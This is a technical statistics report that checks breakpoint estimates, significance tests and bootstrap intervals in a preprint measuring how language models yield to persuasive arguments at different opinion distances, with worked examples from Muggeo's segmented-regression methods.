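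Seven of Phi-4's trials are missing from the published cells. In the models whose cells are all printed, the trials at distances 1 and 5 always add up to the number of dilemmas. Phi-4 has 67 dilemmas and 60 trials at distance 5, so the missing seven are at distance 1. Given the model's overall average, their mean is about 0.47. With that value, the line through distances 1 and 2 meets the line through distances 3 to 6 at 2.29, the published value.

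Phi-4's breakpoint, one of the five that Wang and Koch call tightly identified, therefore depends on those seven trials out of 268. Without them, splitting the remaining levels between 3 and 4 gives lines that cross at 2.35, and splitting them between 4 and 5 gives lines that cross at about 5.01. Neither crossing falls between the two levels where the data were split, though the second is so close to 5 that rounding could change that result.

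### Flat stretches

The next table shows the squared error for a range of breakpoints, all own arithmetic. The first row is for a single straight line.

| Breakpoint | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen-2.5 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.862 | 0.995 | 0.365 |
| Anywhere from 1 to 2 | 1.648 | 0.670 | 0.258 |
| 2.5 | 1.830 | 0.872 | 0.358 |
| 3 | 1.609 | 0.958 | 0.364 |
| 3.5 | 1.390 | 0.829 | 0.343 |
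| 4 | 1.256 | 0.675 | 0.314 |
| 4.5 | 1.293 | 0.645 | 0.262 |
| Anywhere from 5 to 6 | 1.515 | 0.716 | 0.204 |

Every breakpoint between 1 and 2 fits equally well, because only one level lies to its left. Levels 2 to 6 alone determine the upper line, and wherever the lower line meets it, the lower line can be given a slope that takes it exactly through the mean at level 1. For GPT-5.4-mini, that slope is 0.57 if the breakpoint is at 1.2 and 0.10 if it is at 1.8. Both fits predict the same outcome at all six tested distances, so, as with the location of a jump, more trials at these distances would not help to choose between them. The same is true of breakpoints between 5 and 6, where only one level lies to the right.

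For Sonnet, the squared error has a clear minimum near 4.08 and a second, shallower valley between 1 and 2, with a ridge around 2.5 separating them. A search that only moves downhill could end in either valley. Qwen-2.5 also has two valleys, but they are almost equally deep, with an error of 0.645 at 4.51 and 0.670 anywhere from 1 to 2. The published estimate of 4.52 is the best fit by only a small margin.

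For GPT-5.4-mini, the error is lowest on the flat stretch of breakpoints from 5 to 6, and the next-lowest valley is from 1 to 2. At the published breakpoint of 2.09 the error is 0.288, slightly worse than anywhere between 1 and 2 and clearly worse than between 5 and 6. These differences are tiny beside the variation between individual trials, about 20 in the same units, so there is little evidence in the data for any breakpoint over another.

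With six levels, a full search needs to check only seven candidate joins: levels 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the point where the two fitted lines cross for each of the three ways to split the levels with at least two on each side. A join anywhere between levels 1 and 2 gives the same fit as a join at level 2, and a join anywhere between levels 5 and 6 gives the same fit as a join at level 5.

### Muggeo's algorithm

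Instead of trying every breakpoint, Muggeo's method starts from a guess and improves it. With one breakpoint and no other variables in the regression, each round has three steps:

1. Divide the data at the current guess and fit a separate line to each side.
2. Find the point where the two lines cross.
3. Make that point the new guess, and stop once it no longer moves.

In Muggeo's paper the same steps appear as a single regression. He adds a column that lets the lines come apart at the current guess $\tilde\psi$:

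$$y = a + b\,x + c\,\max(0,\; x-\tilde\psi) - \gamma\, I(x>\tilde\psi) + \text{error}$$

The indicator $I$ is 1 above the guess and 0 elsewhere, so $\gamma$ is the gap between the lines at the guess. Above the guess, the second line is $a + bx + c(x-\tilde\psi) - \gamma$. It equals the first line, $a + bx$, where $c(x-\tilde\psi) = \gamma$, which gives the update

$$\psi_{\text{new}} = \tilde\psi + \frac{\gamma}{c}$$

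When the method has converged, the gap is close to zero and the two lines meet at the breakpoint. The single regression is more practical than a drawing with two lines because it extends to several breakpoints, more variables and other kinds of regression model.

For Sonnet, the search can start with a guess of 3.5. At that point, the line through distances 1 to 3 has a height of 0.090 and the line through distances 4 to 6 has a height of 0.002. The gap, calculated from the unrounded heights, is 0.087. The slopes differ by 0.105, so the guess moves up by 0.087 / 0.105, or 0.83, to 4.33. Distance 4 is now below the guess, so it joins distances 1 to 3. The lines fitted to the new groups cross at 4.08, which leaves the groups unchanged, so the next round gives the same answer and the search ends.

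A starting guess of 2.5 fails on the first iteration. The lower group contains only distances 1 and 2, and the line through them rises by 0.195 per step, while the upper line falls. The two lines cross at 0.82, below the lowest distance in the data, so there are no points to the left of the new guess to fit a line to.

The starting guess can take any value, but with six levels the lines depend only on which two levels it falls between. Starts of 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 therefore cover every start that leaves at least two levels on each side. The table shows the result of each.

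| Model | From 2.5 | From 3.5 | From 4.5 | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.82 | 4.33, then 4.08 | 4.08 | 4.08 |
| Phi-4 | 2.29 | 2.50, then 2.29 | 4.35 | 2.29 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 1.62 | 5.48 | 4.51 | 4.52 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.53 | 7.16 | 5.20 | 2.09 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | about 1.86 | far outside | about 5.07 | none |

The fit for Qwen-2.5 reaches its best breakpoint from only one of the three starting values. For GPT-5.4-mini, every starting value moves the breakpoint either outside the range of the data or to a position with only a single level on one side, where the next round cannot fit a slope. The same happens for Qwen-3.7-Max, which agrees with the published failure to converge. The Qwen-3.7-Max row is less certain than the others because it depends on two unprinted trials at distance 1, whose average has to be inferred from rounded figures.

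Phi-4 has a different problem. Starting from a guess of 4.5, the method settles at 4.35 with a gap of zero. This is a local solution, but its squared error is about 0.45, compared with about 0.05 at 2.29. A convergence message would look the same in both cases. Muggeo warns that the algorithm may not find the best overall fit, and recommends running it from several starting guesses.

Wang and Koch do not name their fitting routine. It was probably iterative, because a grid search always returns some breakpoint and would have produced no failed fits to count. The published fit for GPT-5.4-mini also seems not to have converged. With the breakpoint held at 2.09, the hand calculation gives a least-squares slope of +0.039 before it, whereas the preprint reports +0.053. The routine may have stopped without reaching a solution because there was none nearby.

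### What a failure to converge can mean

A fitting routine can fail for several reasons, and the error message rarely shows which one applies. Plotting the squared error against the breakpoint, with values like those in the table above, usually shows the cause.

A bad starting value is the least serious cause of a failed run. In that case, the plot has a clear minimum inside the range, and the fit reaches it from other starting values, as it does for Sonnet. The run from 2.5 fails because of the ridge in Sonnet's squared error, so its failure is not evidence against a breakpoint at 4.08.

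If the response has no breakpoint, the two lines have nearly the same slope. The update divides by the change of slope, $c$, so a small $c$ moves the guess a long way. For example, GPT-5.4-mini's guess jumps from 3.5 to 7.16 because the slopes on the two sides are −0.049 and −0.033. On the plot, the squared error is never much lower than for a single straight line. A statistical test is needed to decide how much lower it must be for a breakpoint to be credible. Convergence is not enough, because random scatter bends almost any line a little, and a routine may well converge on data from a straight line.

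When the slope changes near the edge of the tested range, a stretch of possible breakpoints fits equally well, all with much less error than a straight line. This is some evidence of a bend, but it doesn't show where in the outermost gap the bend lies. Running the fit from another starting value won't help. Testing levels inside that gap or beyond it would, but that may be impossible. On Wang and Koch's seven-point answer scale, for example, no distance lies between 5 and 6, and none exceeds 6. A finer scale would allow distances in between.

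Too few levels make all of these problems worse. If a group contains only two levels, its line passes exactly through both means, so the data can't reveal whether the line is wrong. Qwen-2.5's published slope of +0.039 after the breakpoint is the difference between two means, 0.134 (from 26 trials) and 0.095. Small changes in such a mean can move the crossing point out of its gap, so a fitting routine may converge on one sample of dilemmas and fail on the next. In the preprint's bootstrap, the fit failed on most draws for Qwen-2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, and the published intervals depend on how an analyst treats those failed draws.

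The task can be much easier with many levels, as Muggeo's own example shows. He fitted the share of babies born with Down syndrome against the mother's age, in 30 age groups. From a starting guess of 25, the algorithm converged in five rounds on a breakpoint at 31.1 years, with a standard error of 0.7. The risk was roughly constant before that age and rose steeply after it. When he fixed the first slope at zero, the breakpoint hardly moved and its standard error fell to 0.55. The same restriction could make a test of a model's behaviour more precise, but only where the analyst has good reason to expect a flat response on one side. It would suit a claim that a user's first few objections have no effect.

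Sometimes the routine reports a failure when it has nearly finished. In another of Muggeo's examples, which estimates six breakpoints in the growth of a plant organ, the squared error alternated between 0.108 and 0.109 for 30 rounds. Allowing more rounds typically makes no difference. Muggeo suggests either stopping at the better of the two values or taking only part of each calculated step, such as 30%.

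For any fit that converged with difficulty, he also recommends checking that the change of slope is large relative to its standard error and that the remaining gap is small. If a large gap remains, two joined lines may be the wrong description of the data. But this check only covers the neighbourhood of the final estimate. Sonnet's gap is zero at 4.08 but 0.389 at 2.5. Two lines that do not have to meet, divided between distances 2 and 3, would reduce the squared error from 1.255 to 0.198. Some improvement is inevitable, because they use one more parameter and the lower line passes exactly through its two points. Still, the size of the gap suggests a sudden drop that a kink cannot represent.

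### Restarts and software

Several evenly spaced starting guesses are enough for one breakpoint and six levels. With more breakpoints or a noisier curve, the analyst may not know where to start. For such cases, Simon Wood proposed bootstrap restarting in 2001, which uses resampled data to suggest new starting guesses. Kim and Qu (2026), in *Rbreak*, adapt it to breaks in time series. They draw a bootstrap sample, fit it starting from the current breakpoint, and refit the original data starting from the result. They keep the new estimate only if it lowers the squared error on the original data, then repeat. The valleys in the squared error shift from sample to sample, so a search stuck in one valley has a chance of reaching another.

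Kim and Qu found 20 repetitions more than enough, and stress that the procedure is a search method and does not measure uncertainty. The clustered bootstrap behind Wang and Koch's intervals also resamples the data, but does so to measure uncertainty. Restarting helps only when the problem is a poor starting value. For GPT-5.4-mini, any number of restarts would at best find the flat stretch between 5 and 6.

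The R package segmented uses bootstrap restarting by default. According to its manual, Muggeo's *Regression Models with Break-Points / Change-Points Estimation (with Possibly Random Effects)* (2026), it restarts up to ten times and stops early if five restarts in a row give the same squared error. The package can choose a starting guess if the user doesn't supply one.

Some of the package's other defaults matter for evaluations with few levels. In samples as large as these, it looks for breakpoints only between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the input levels. For GPT-5.4-mini, only 8 of 288 trials are at distance 1, so the 5th percentile is distance 2 and the search would exclude the whole stretch from 1 to 2. The search would include that stretch for Sonnet, which has 16 of 280 trials at distance 1. To keep the slopes finite, the package also moves an estimate that comes too close to the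 edge back inside the range, by a factor of 0.95. This rule may therefore determine the exact position of an estimate just inside the edge. The package requires at least two observations on each side of a breakpoint, but these can be two trials at the same level, which is not enough to determine a slope.

*piecewise-regression (aka segmented regression) in Python* (Pilgrim, 2021) describes a similar tool for Python. It follows Muggeo's 2003 method, according to Pilgrim's documentation, *piecewise-regression*, and also includes bootstrap restarting. Another Python package, pwlf, finds the breakpoint with a general-purpose optimiser. Its project page, *fit piecewise linear functions to data*, describes a fast option that runs the optimiser from two starting points by default. Two may be too few for data like Sonnet's, because an optimiser that follows the slope of the squared error can stall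 where the error is flat. Whichever package an evaluator uses, they can check whether the reported breakpoint is the best one by also running the seven candidate fits, which takes a few lines of code.

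## Testing whether there is a breakpoint at all

A routine that fits two lines will often find a breakpoint even in data from a straight line. Wang and Koch's main evidence that their breakpoints are real is ΔAIC, which is positive for five of the eight models. The strength of that evidence depends on how often ΔAIC would be positive if there were no breakpoint. As in the previous section, figures for these models are this report's own calculations from the preprint's rounded tables unless described as published.

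### Why the usual test fails

The natural way to compare the two fits is the likelihood-ratio statistic. For least-squares fits to $n$ trials, it depends only on the total squared error of each:

$$\mathrm{LR} = n \ln \frac{S_{\text{one line}}}{S_{\text{two lines}}}$$

If the extra slope does not improve the fit, the ratio is 1 and LR is zero. When the analyst fixes the breakpoint $\psi$ in advance and the true response is a straight line, LR in a large sample follows a chi-squared distribution with 1 degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 in 5% of studies. The analyst can therefore reject the straight line at the 5% level if LR is above 3.84.

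That calculation no longer holds once the analyst estimates $\psi$ from the same data. The estimate is the breakpoint with the smallest squared error, so LR is the largest of many statistics, one for each possible breakpoint. It is therefore more likely to be large by chance than if the breakpoint were fixed in advance.

Counting $\psi$ as a second extra parameter and using chi-squared with 2 degrees of freedom does not solve the problem in general. The theory behind that distribution assumes that each parameter has a true value, which the estimate approaches as the sample grows. If the slope does not change, then $c = 0$ and the term $c\,\max(0,\,x-\psi)$ is zero whatever $\psi$ is, so there is no true $\psi$ for the estimate to approach. The statistician Robert Davies analysed this situation in papers of 1977 and 1987, whose titles refer to a "nuisance parameter" that is "present only under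 the alternative".

### Correcting for the search

Davies's remedy is to compute an upper bound on the p-value, which makes the test slightly conservative. The version in Muggeo's package `segmented` takes ten evenly spaced candidate breakpoints, tests for a change of slope at each as if it were the only one, and picks the smallest p-value. It then adds a correction that depends on how much the test statistic varies between candidates. If the statistic hardly varies, the ten tests are nearly the same test repeated, so the correction is small.

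For a large sample with equal scatter at every level, the bound has a simple form:

$$P(\mathrm{LR} > u) \;\le\; P(\chi^2_1 > u) + \frac{L}{\pi}\, e^{-u/2}$$

The first term is the ordinary p-value for a single fixed breakpoint. The second corrects for searching over several candidate breakpoints, and $L$ measures how different the candidates are from one another. With six levels, $L$ depends only on the number of trials at each level. To calculate it, the analyst constructs a column $\max(0, x-\psi)$ for each breakpoint $\psi$ at 2, 3, 4 and 5, removes the straight-line trend from each column, and calculates the correlation between neighbouring columns. $L$ is the sum of the three angles whose cosines are these correlations.

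For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the correlations are 0.72, 0.76 and 0.73, and the angles add up to 2.22 radians. This raises the 5% critical value from 3.84 to about 6.0. An analyst who searched for the breakpoint but still used 3.84 would report a false breakpoint in up to 15% of studies. The corrected value is almost the same as the chi-squared value with 2 degrees of freedom (5.99) only by coincidence, because there are six levels. With many closely spaced levels, the candidate breakpoints differ more from one another and the critical value is higher.

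Muggeo's score test averages the column $\max(0, x-\psi)$ over the candidate breakpoints and tests whether adding the averaged column improves on the straight line, so it doesn't need to search over them. The column does not depend on the outcomes, so an ordinary t-test is valid. According to R Documentation's *Testing for existence of one breakpoint*, simulations show that this test has more power than Davies's when there is one breakpoint, but it can have less when there are two or more. *Regression Models with Break-Points / Change-Points (with Possibly Random Effects) Estimation* (Muggeo, 2022) adds that the advantage is greatest when the signal is weak relative to the noise.

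The averaged column is almost a parabola. For ten candidates between 1 and 6, its values at the six levels are 0, 0.14, 0.47, 0.97, 1.64 and 2.50, while $(x-1)^2/10$ gives 0, 0.10, 0.40, 0.90, 1.60 and 2.50. The score test therefore gives nearly the same answer as adding a squared term to the straight line. It is a good test of whether the response is straight, but a significant result is just as compatible with a smooth curve as with a kink. For Sonnet, the test gives a t-value of about 2.1 and a p-value of about 0.04.

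Other methods replace the formula with simulation. In 1996 the economist Bruce Hansen showed how to simulate the distribution of the largest statistic for the data at hand. Kim and Qu's package for time series also simulates its critical values, because they depend on the number of breaks and on any restrictions on the coefficients. Their test can use standard errors that allow for unequal scatter and correlation over time.

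Cancer researchers often describe trends in cancer rates with joinpoint regression, which fits straight segments that meet at estimated points. In 2000 Kim and others proposed a permutation test for it. The analyst fits a single straight line, shuffles its residuals among the observations, adds them back to the line, and refits both the single line and the two-segment model. This is repeated many times, and the p-value is the share of shuffled datasets in which two segments improve on one line by at least as much as in the real data.

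Shuffling all the residuals is risky in a model evaluation. It breaks up the clusters, and it moves residuals from levels with a lot of scatter to levels with very little. Sonnet's outcomes vary a great deal at distances 1 to 3 and hardly at all from distance 4 onwards. A version that keeps each item whole works as follows:

1. Fit the straight line to all trials and record each trial's residual.
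2. For each item, toss a coin. On heads, leave all of its residuals unchanged, and on tails, reverse the sign of every one.
3. Add the residuals back to the line's predictions. This gives an artificial dataset with realistic scatter but no breakpoint.
4. Fit one line and the best pair of lines, and record LR.
5. Repeat 999 times. If $m$ of the artificial values are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(m+1)/1000$.

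Reversing the signs of residuals suits Wang and Koch's design better than exchanging residuals between dilemmas, because different dilemmas contribute different distances. In step 4, an iterative fitting routine would often fail because the artificial data have no breakpoint to find, and discarding the datasets where it failed would distort the p-value. The seven candidate fits from the previous section always produce an answer and are quick enough to run a thousand times.

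### What ΔAIC measures

The segmented fit has two more parameters than the straight line, so AIC charges it 4 extra points:

$$\Delta\mathrm{AIC} = \mathrm{LR} - 4$$

LR is never negative at the best breakpoint, so ΔAIC cannot fall below −4. The published −2.9 for GPT-5.4-mini is therefore close to the lowest possible value, even though it looks like a modest deficit. Sonnet's +5.4 corresponds to an LR of 9.4.

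Zero is a lenient cut-off for ΔAIC. Even if LR followed a regular chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, it would exceed 4 with probability $e^{-2}$, so ΔAIC would be positive in 13.5% of studies without a breakpoint. Davies's bound for Sonnet's trial counts is almost the same, at 14%. If no model had a breakpoint and the eight tests were independent, at least one ΔAIC would be positive 69% of the time. The tests share dilemmas and arguments, so the true figure is probably different. Still, Wang and Koch found five positive values among the eight models, more than the one or so expected by chance.

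The table converts each published ΔAIC into LR and an upper bound on the p-value. The last column comes from a different analysis in the preprint, a regression with a squared distance term. In that regression, Wang and Koch controlled for how confident and how extreme the model's own answer was, and clustered the standard errors by dilemma. Because the score test is very close to a test of a squared term, this column approximates the result of a clustered score test.

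| Model | ΔAIC (published) | LR | p-value, at most | p-value of squared term (published) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +20.4 | 24.4 | below 0.0001 | below 0.001 |
| Phi-4 | +9.5 | 13.5 | 0.001 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 | +8.6 | 12.6 | 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +5.4 | 9.4 | 0.009 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +4.8 | 8.8 | 0.012 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 0.24 | above 0.10 |
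| GPT-5.4-mini | −2.9 | 1.1 | about 0.7 | above 0.10 |

Qwen-3.7-Max is missing because its segmented fit did not converge. Its squared term was not significant either.

Holm's method corrects for the number of tests by multiplying the smallest p-value by eight, the next by seven, and so on. After this correction, the p-values for all five models with a positive ΔAIC are still below 0.05, but only just for Sonnet (0.043) and GPT-4o (0.047). The results for these two models are not significant in the last column. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises each parameter by $\ln n$ instead of 2, also favours the straight line for both. With Sonnet's 280 trials, the penalty for the two extra parameters is 11.3, more than its LR of 9.4. The evidence against a straight line is therefore solid for DeepSeek, Phi-4 and GPT-5.4, and borderline for Sonnet and GPT-4o.

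Correlation between trials within a dilemma adds to the doubt. The published ΔAIC values appear to have been calculated as if every trial were independent, since for Sonnet the straight line's published slope and fit imply a ΔAIC between 5.3 and 6.1 on that assumption. But the preprint's clustered standard error for that line's slope is about 1.28 times the ordinary one, so the variance is 1.6 times as large. If the same ratio applied to the change of slope, LR would fall from 9.4 to 5.8 and the p-value would rise to about 0.055.

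The ratio may well be different for a change of slope. Sonnet's outcomes are almost constant at long distances, so a calculation that assumes equal scatter overstates the uncertainty of its flat stretch there. On its own, this would strengthen the evidence for a bend near distance 4. Clustering could strengthen or weaken the evidence, since comparisons between distances within the same dilemma are more precise when its trials resemble one another. The sign-reversal simulation would account for all of this, but it needs data from the individual trials.

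Another option is to change the penalty. The statistician Yoshiyuki Ninomiya derived a version of AIC for models with sudden jumps, in which the penalty for each change-point is 6 points instead of 2. That penalty does not apply to a kink, where the two lines meet. For Sonnet's six levels, the formula behind Davies's bound gives a fair penalty of at most 4.8 points for the slope and breakpoint together when no breakpoint exists. With that penalty, all five positive ΔAIC values would stay positive. The usual penalty is slightly too small, but the bigger weakness of ΔAIC here is that a positive value is such weak evidence.

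### Better than a straight line, but still wrong

Wang and Koch take the ΔAIC values of 4.8 to 20.4 as a sign that a "phase change" from accommodation to resistance is salient across models. The comparison cannot show this, because the better of the two fits may still describe the data badly, and neither fit includes a sudden change in the outcome.

A lack-of-fit test asks whether a fitted curve misses the cell means by more than the scatter between trials would explain. Six separate means use six parameters and the two-line fit uses four, which leaves two degrees of freedom for the misfit. For Sonnet, the squared error between the lines and the cell means is 1.255, and the published ΔAIC implies a scatter within cells of about 16.5, on 280 − 6 = 274 degrees of freedom:

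$$F = \frac{1.255/2}{16.5/274} \approx 10.4$$

If the two-line model were right, a value this large would occur less than once in 10,000 studies. Almost all of the misfit comes from distances 1 and 2, where the hand calculation already showed a poor fit.

The test exaggerates the misfit, though, because it assumes equal scatter at all distances. Sonnet's scatter is concentrated in the first three cells, where the outcomes are close to all or nothing. With standard errors that allow for this, the means at distances 1 and 2 each lie a little under two standard errors from the line, and the p-value for the misfit is closer to 0.03. This calculation also ignores clustering. The two-line model probably misses a rise from distance 1 to distance 2, but 16 trials at distance 1 are too few to be sure.

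DeepSeek, a clearer case, has by far the largest ΔAIC, but its fitted line rises up to the breakpoint and then falls. The straight line through the same data is nearly flat (published slope +0.011), so it fits a peak very badly, and almost any curve with a hump would fit better. The large ΔAIC is therefore strong evidence of a peak near distance 3 or 4. A limit of acceptance in Wang and Koch's sense, however, would require DeepSeek to take up nearby views most readily and distant ones least. Instead, it gains more at distance 6 (0.078) than at the shortest distances, where the average gain is negative.

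The preprint describes DeepSeek as the one non-monotonic case and notes that it accommodates distant views more. But it still counts DeepSeek's breakpoint among its five tightly identified thresholds and uses DeepSeek's ΔAIC as the top of the quoted range. The human theory predicts a similar peak, but in the overall shift in attitude, and DeepSeek closes a larger share of a long gap than of a short one.

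The peak also depends on only 27 trials, 12 at distance 1 and 15 at distance 2. The preprint's table of cell means omits them, but the published slope and overall average imply means of roughly −0.09 at distance 1 and zero at distance 2. Without these trials, ΔAIC would fall from +20.4 to slightly below zero, and the straight line would have the lower AIC.

### Breakpoints fixed in advance

An analyst who has a reason to expect a change at a particular level can put the breakpoint there and skip the search. LR then follows a chi-squared distribution with 1 degree of freedom, and the AIC penalty for the extra slope is only 2 points. The test is simpler and has more power if the chosen level is right. It is valid only if the analyst chose that level without looking at the outcomes.

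Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, used a fixed breakpoint to study how language models drift out of an assigned role. Each model played a student with ADHD in a 28-turn conversation. Four judge models rated the student's visible symptoms from 0 to 54 at seven checkpoints. In the 200 control conversations, which had no intervention, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6. The researchers compared five descriptions of this decline, using models that allowed each conversation its own starting level and rate of change. The misfit column in the table, calculated here from the published AIC values, compares each description with one that fits a separate mean at every checkpoint.

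| Description of the decline | Parameters | AIC above the best | Misfit (chi-squared) | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 6 | 187.2 | 191.8 | 5 |
| Quadratic curve | 7 | 67.6 | 70.2 | 4 |
| Logarithmic curve | 6 | 18.1 | 22.7 | 5 |
| Separate mean at each checkpoint | 11 | 5.4 | – | – |
| Two lines meeting at checkpoint 2 | 7 | 0 | 2.6 | 4 |

The two-line model beats the straight line with a chi-squared of 189.19 on 1 degree of freedom. Unlike Sonnet's fit, it also passes the lack-of-fit test, with a misfit of 2.6 on 4 degrees of freedom, which is less than expected by chance. The logarithmic curve fails that test, but it removes 169 of the 187 points separating the straight line from the two-line model, with no breakpoint and no more parameters than the straight line. Comparing the two-line model with the straight line alone would therefore have greatly overstated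 the evidence for a bend.

Leins and colleagues explain that they placed the breakpoint at checkpoint 2 because their interventions could first affect the ratings at checkpoint 3. This is a good reason that does not depend on the outcomes, but it applies only to the conversations with interventions. The comparison used the control conversations, in which nothing changed at checkpoint 2. They also chose the two-line form after comparing its fit with the alternatives on those same conversations. They describe the later tests of the interventions as pre-specified but mention no preregistration, so readers cannot confirm that they fixed the location before seeing the control data.

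This hardly matters for whether a bend exists. If they had tried all five checkpoints from 2 to 6 and reported the best, multiplying the p-value by five would correct for that, and with a chi-squared of 189 it would still be extremely small. The bend's location is less certain. Only one checkpoint lies before checkpoint 2, so a breakpoint anywhere between 1 and 2 would fit equally well. The test shows that the first rating lies well above the line through the other six. The average fell by roughly 8 points between the first two checkpoints and then by 2.4 per checkpoint (own arithmetic for the first figure). The early drop might be over within the first few turns after checkpoint 1.

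When nothing in the design suggests a location, analysts sometimes fix the breakpoint at the median input level. The test remains valid but can miss a breakpoint elsewhere. Phi-4's best breakpoint is at 2.29, with a ΔAIC of +9.5. The median distance in its trials is 4, and a breakpoint fixed there gives a ΔAIC of only +0.4 and a p-value of about 0.12. An analyst who ran only this test might conclude that Phi-4 has no threshold.

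This risk applies to any evaluation with a graded input. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports four preregistered studies that simulated groups of language-model agents. The first study used groups of ten and varied the share of agents given an alignment instruction. A larger share reduced an index of harmful group behaviour in English but increased it in Japanese. A natural follow-up would be to ask whether either effect begins at a particular share.

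Suppose an analyst tested a breakpoint at the median share in each language and obtained ΔAIC values of +1.5 and −1.9. With a fixed breakpoint, these correspond to LR values of 3.5 and 0.1, and to p-values of 0.06 and 0.75. The first result is close to significance. The second gives no sign of a bend at the median, but the response could still bend at a lower or higher share. Neither result would justify concluding that there is no threshold.

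To support that conclusion, the analyst has to show that the test would probably have detected a threshold large enough to matter. The segmented package includes a function, documented by D'Angelo and Muggeo, that calculates a study's power or required sample size for a single breakpoint. In a rough calculation using Sonnet's trial counts and average scatter, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a slope change of 0.10 per step when the breakpoint is fixed at distance 4. At distance 2, with few trials below it, the change has to be 0.21 for the same chance of detection. Both figures rise by about a sixth if the analyst has to search for the breakpoint.

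A confidence interval for the change in slope is also more informative than ΔAIC. For Phi-4, with the breakpoint fixed at distance 4, the estimated change is 0.05 per step, with an ordinary 95% interval from about −0.01 to 0.11. Phi-4's overall slope is −0.059, so the data are compatible both with no bend at distance 4 and with a change nearly twice the size of the overall slope.

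## Bootstrap intervals for the location of a breakpoint

A significant test shows that a response bends, but a developer who wants to act on a threshold also needs to know where. Wang and Koch give a 95% interval for each breakpoint, from a clustered bootstrap with 1,000 draws. The table compares the width of each interval with the tested range of distances, from 1 to 6. Unless described as published, figures for their models were calculated for this report from the preprint's rounded tables.

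| Model | 95% interval (published) | Share of the range | Failed draws, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.42 to 4.44 | 20% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.02 to 4.00 | 20% | 25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.20 to 4.94 | 35% | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 2.22 to 4.37 | 43% | 25 |
| Phi-4 | 2.03 to 4.70 | 53% | 72 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 2.02 to 5.10 | 62% | 731 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 1.24 to 4.97 | 75% | 684 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.22 to 5.35 | 83% | 736 |

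If the bootstrap breakpoints were spread evenly between 1 and 6, the 95% interval would cover 95% of that range. GPT-5.4-mini's interval covers 83%, which is not much less. The preprint calls Qwen-3.7-Max's interval "usable", although it covers 62% of the range.

### Drawing whole items

The clustered bootstrap has four steps:

1. Draw as many items as the study has, with replacement, and give each drawn item all of its trials. An item drawn twice counts twice.
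2. Fit the best pair of joined lines to this new dataset and record the breakpoint.
3. Repeat both steps at least 1,000 times.
4. Sort the recorded breakpoints. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

For Sonnet, each draw takes 70 dilemmas with replacement from the original 70, so about 44 different ones appear on average. This imitates repeating the study with new dilemmas, each with its own set of related trials.

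Drawing single trials instead can make the intervals too narrow. Suppose an evaluator runs every trial ten times and the model gives the same answer each time. The dataset is ten times as large but contains no new information. A bootstrap of single trials would still make the intervals about a third as wide, since the square root of ten is about 3.2, whereas a bootstrap of whole items would leave them unchanged.

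Drawing single trials can also make intervals too wide. Some dilemmas may leave a model more open to persuasion at every distance. If the study tests every dilemma at all six distances, these differences raise or lower a dilemma's outcomes together and do not affect the slopes. Single-trial draws would include some dilemmas more often at one distance than at another, which adds variation that a real repetition of the study would not have.

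Wang and Koch's design falls between these cases. Their trial counts imply that each dilemma contributes four consecutive distances, and that the model's own answer determines which four. For Sonnet, 16 dilemmas cover distances 1 to 4, 21 cover 2 to 5, and the remaining 33 cover 3 to 6. The clustered standard error of the straight-line slope ranges from about 0.9 times the ordinary one, for Qwen-3.7-Max, to about 1.5 times, for GPT-4o. Unequal scatter also affects this ratio, but no single correction would suit all eight models. Resampling whole dilemmas works whether clustering raises or lowers the standard error, and the analyst does not have to estimate how strongly the trials resemble each other.

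The method needs a reasonable number of items at every level. Only 7 of Phi-4's 67 dilemmas include distance 1, so by chance about 7% of bootstrap draws contain three or fewer of them.

### A kink, a jump or a straight line

Whether the bootstrap gives a valid interval depends on the true shape of the response. If the response has a kink and the analyst fits two lines that must meet, the estimated breakpoint behaves like an ordinary regression coefficient in large samples. Its error is approximately normal and shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, as Hidalgo, Lee and Seo (2017) explain in *Robust Inference for Threshold Regression Models*. Seijo and Sen (2011) state in *Change-point in stochastic design regression and the bootstrap* that the bootstrap is generally reliable for estimates of this kind.

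With six levels, if the two lines cross in a gap between adjacent levels and at least two levels lie on each side, the crossing point is a smooth function of the cell means. Small changes in the means then move the breakpoint by small, nearly proportional amounts. This no longer holds when the noise is large enough to push the crossing point out of its gap, which happens easily with a few hundred trials.

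The square-root rate also depends on making the lines meet. Suppose the truth is a kink but the analyst fits two separate lines, to allow for a jump. If the analyst places the break a distance $g$ too far to the right, the fit goes wrong only within that stretch, and only slightly, because the two true lines are still close together there. With $c$ for the change of slope, the extra squared error is proportional to

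$$\int_0^g (c\,x)^2\,dx = \frac{c^2 g^3}{3}$$

For a small $g$, this is much less than the loss of fit in an ordinary problem, which grows with $g^2$. A misplaced break is therefore hard to detect from the data, and Hidalgo and colleagues prove that the error in its estimated location shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size. Halving that error takes eight times as many observations, compared with four times as many in an ordinary problem.

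If the response jumps at the breakpoint, the location estimate is much more precise, but the ordinary bootstrap fails. Seijo and Sen simulated responses with two flat levels and a jump between them, in samples of 50, 200 and 500 observations, and counted how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true location.

| Bootstrap method | Content of each draw | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | As many observations as the sample has, with replacement | 79% to 83% |
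| Residual | The original input levels, with reshuffled residuals | 73% to 90% |
| Smaller draws | Fewer observations than the sample has (70 out of 200, for example) | 87% to 91% |
| Smoothed | New input levels from a smooth estimate of their distribution, with residuals | 93% to 96% |

More data did not help the ordinary bootstrap, whose intervals still covered the true location only 81% of the time with 500 observations. The low coverage did not come from short intervals. In one setting with 50 observations, the ordinary bootstrap's intervals were longer on average than the smoothed bootstrap's (1.14 against 0.94) but missed the jump more often.

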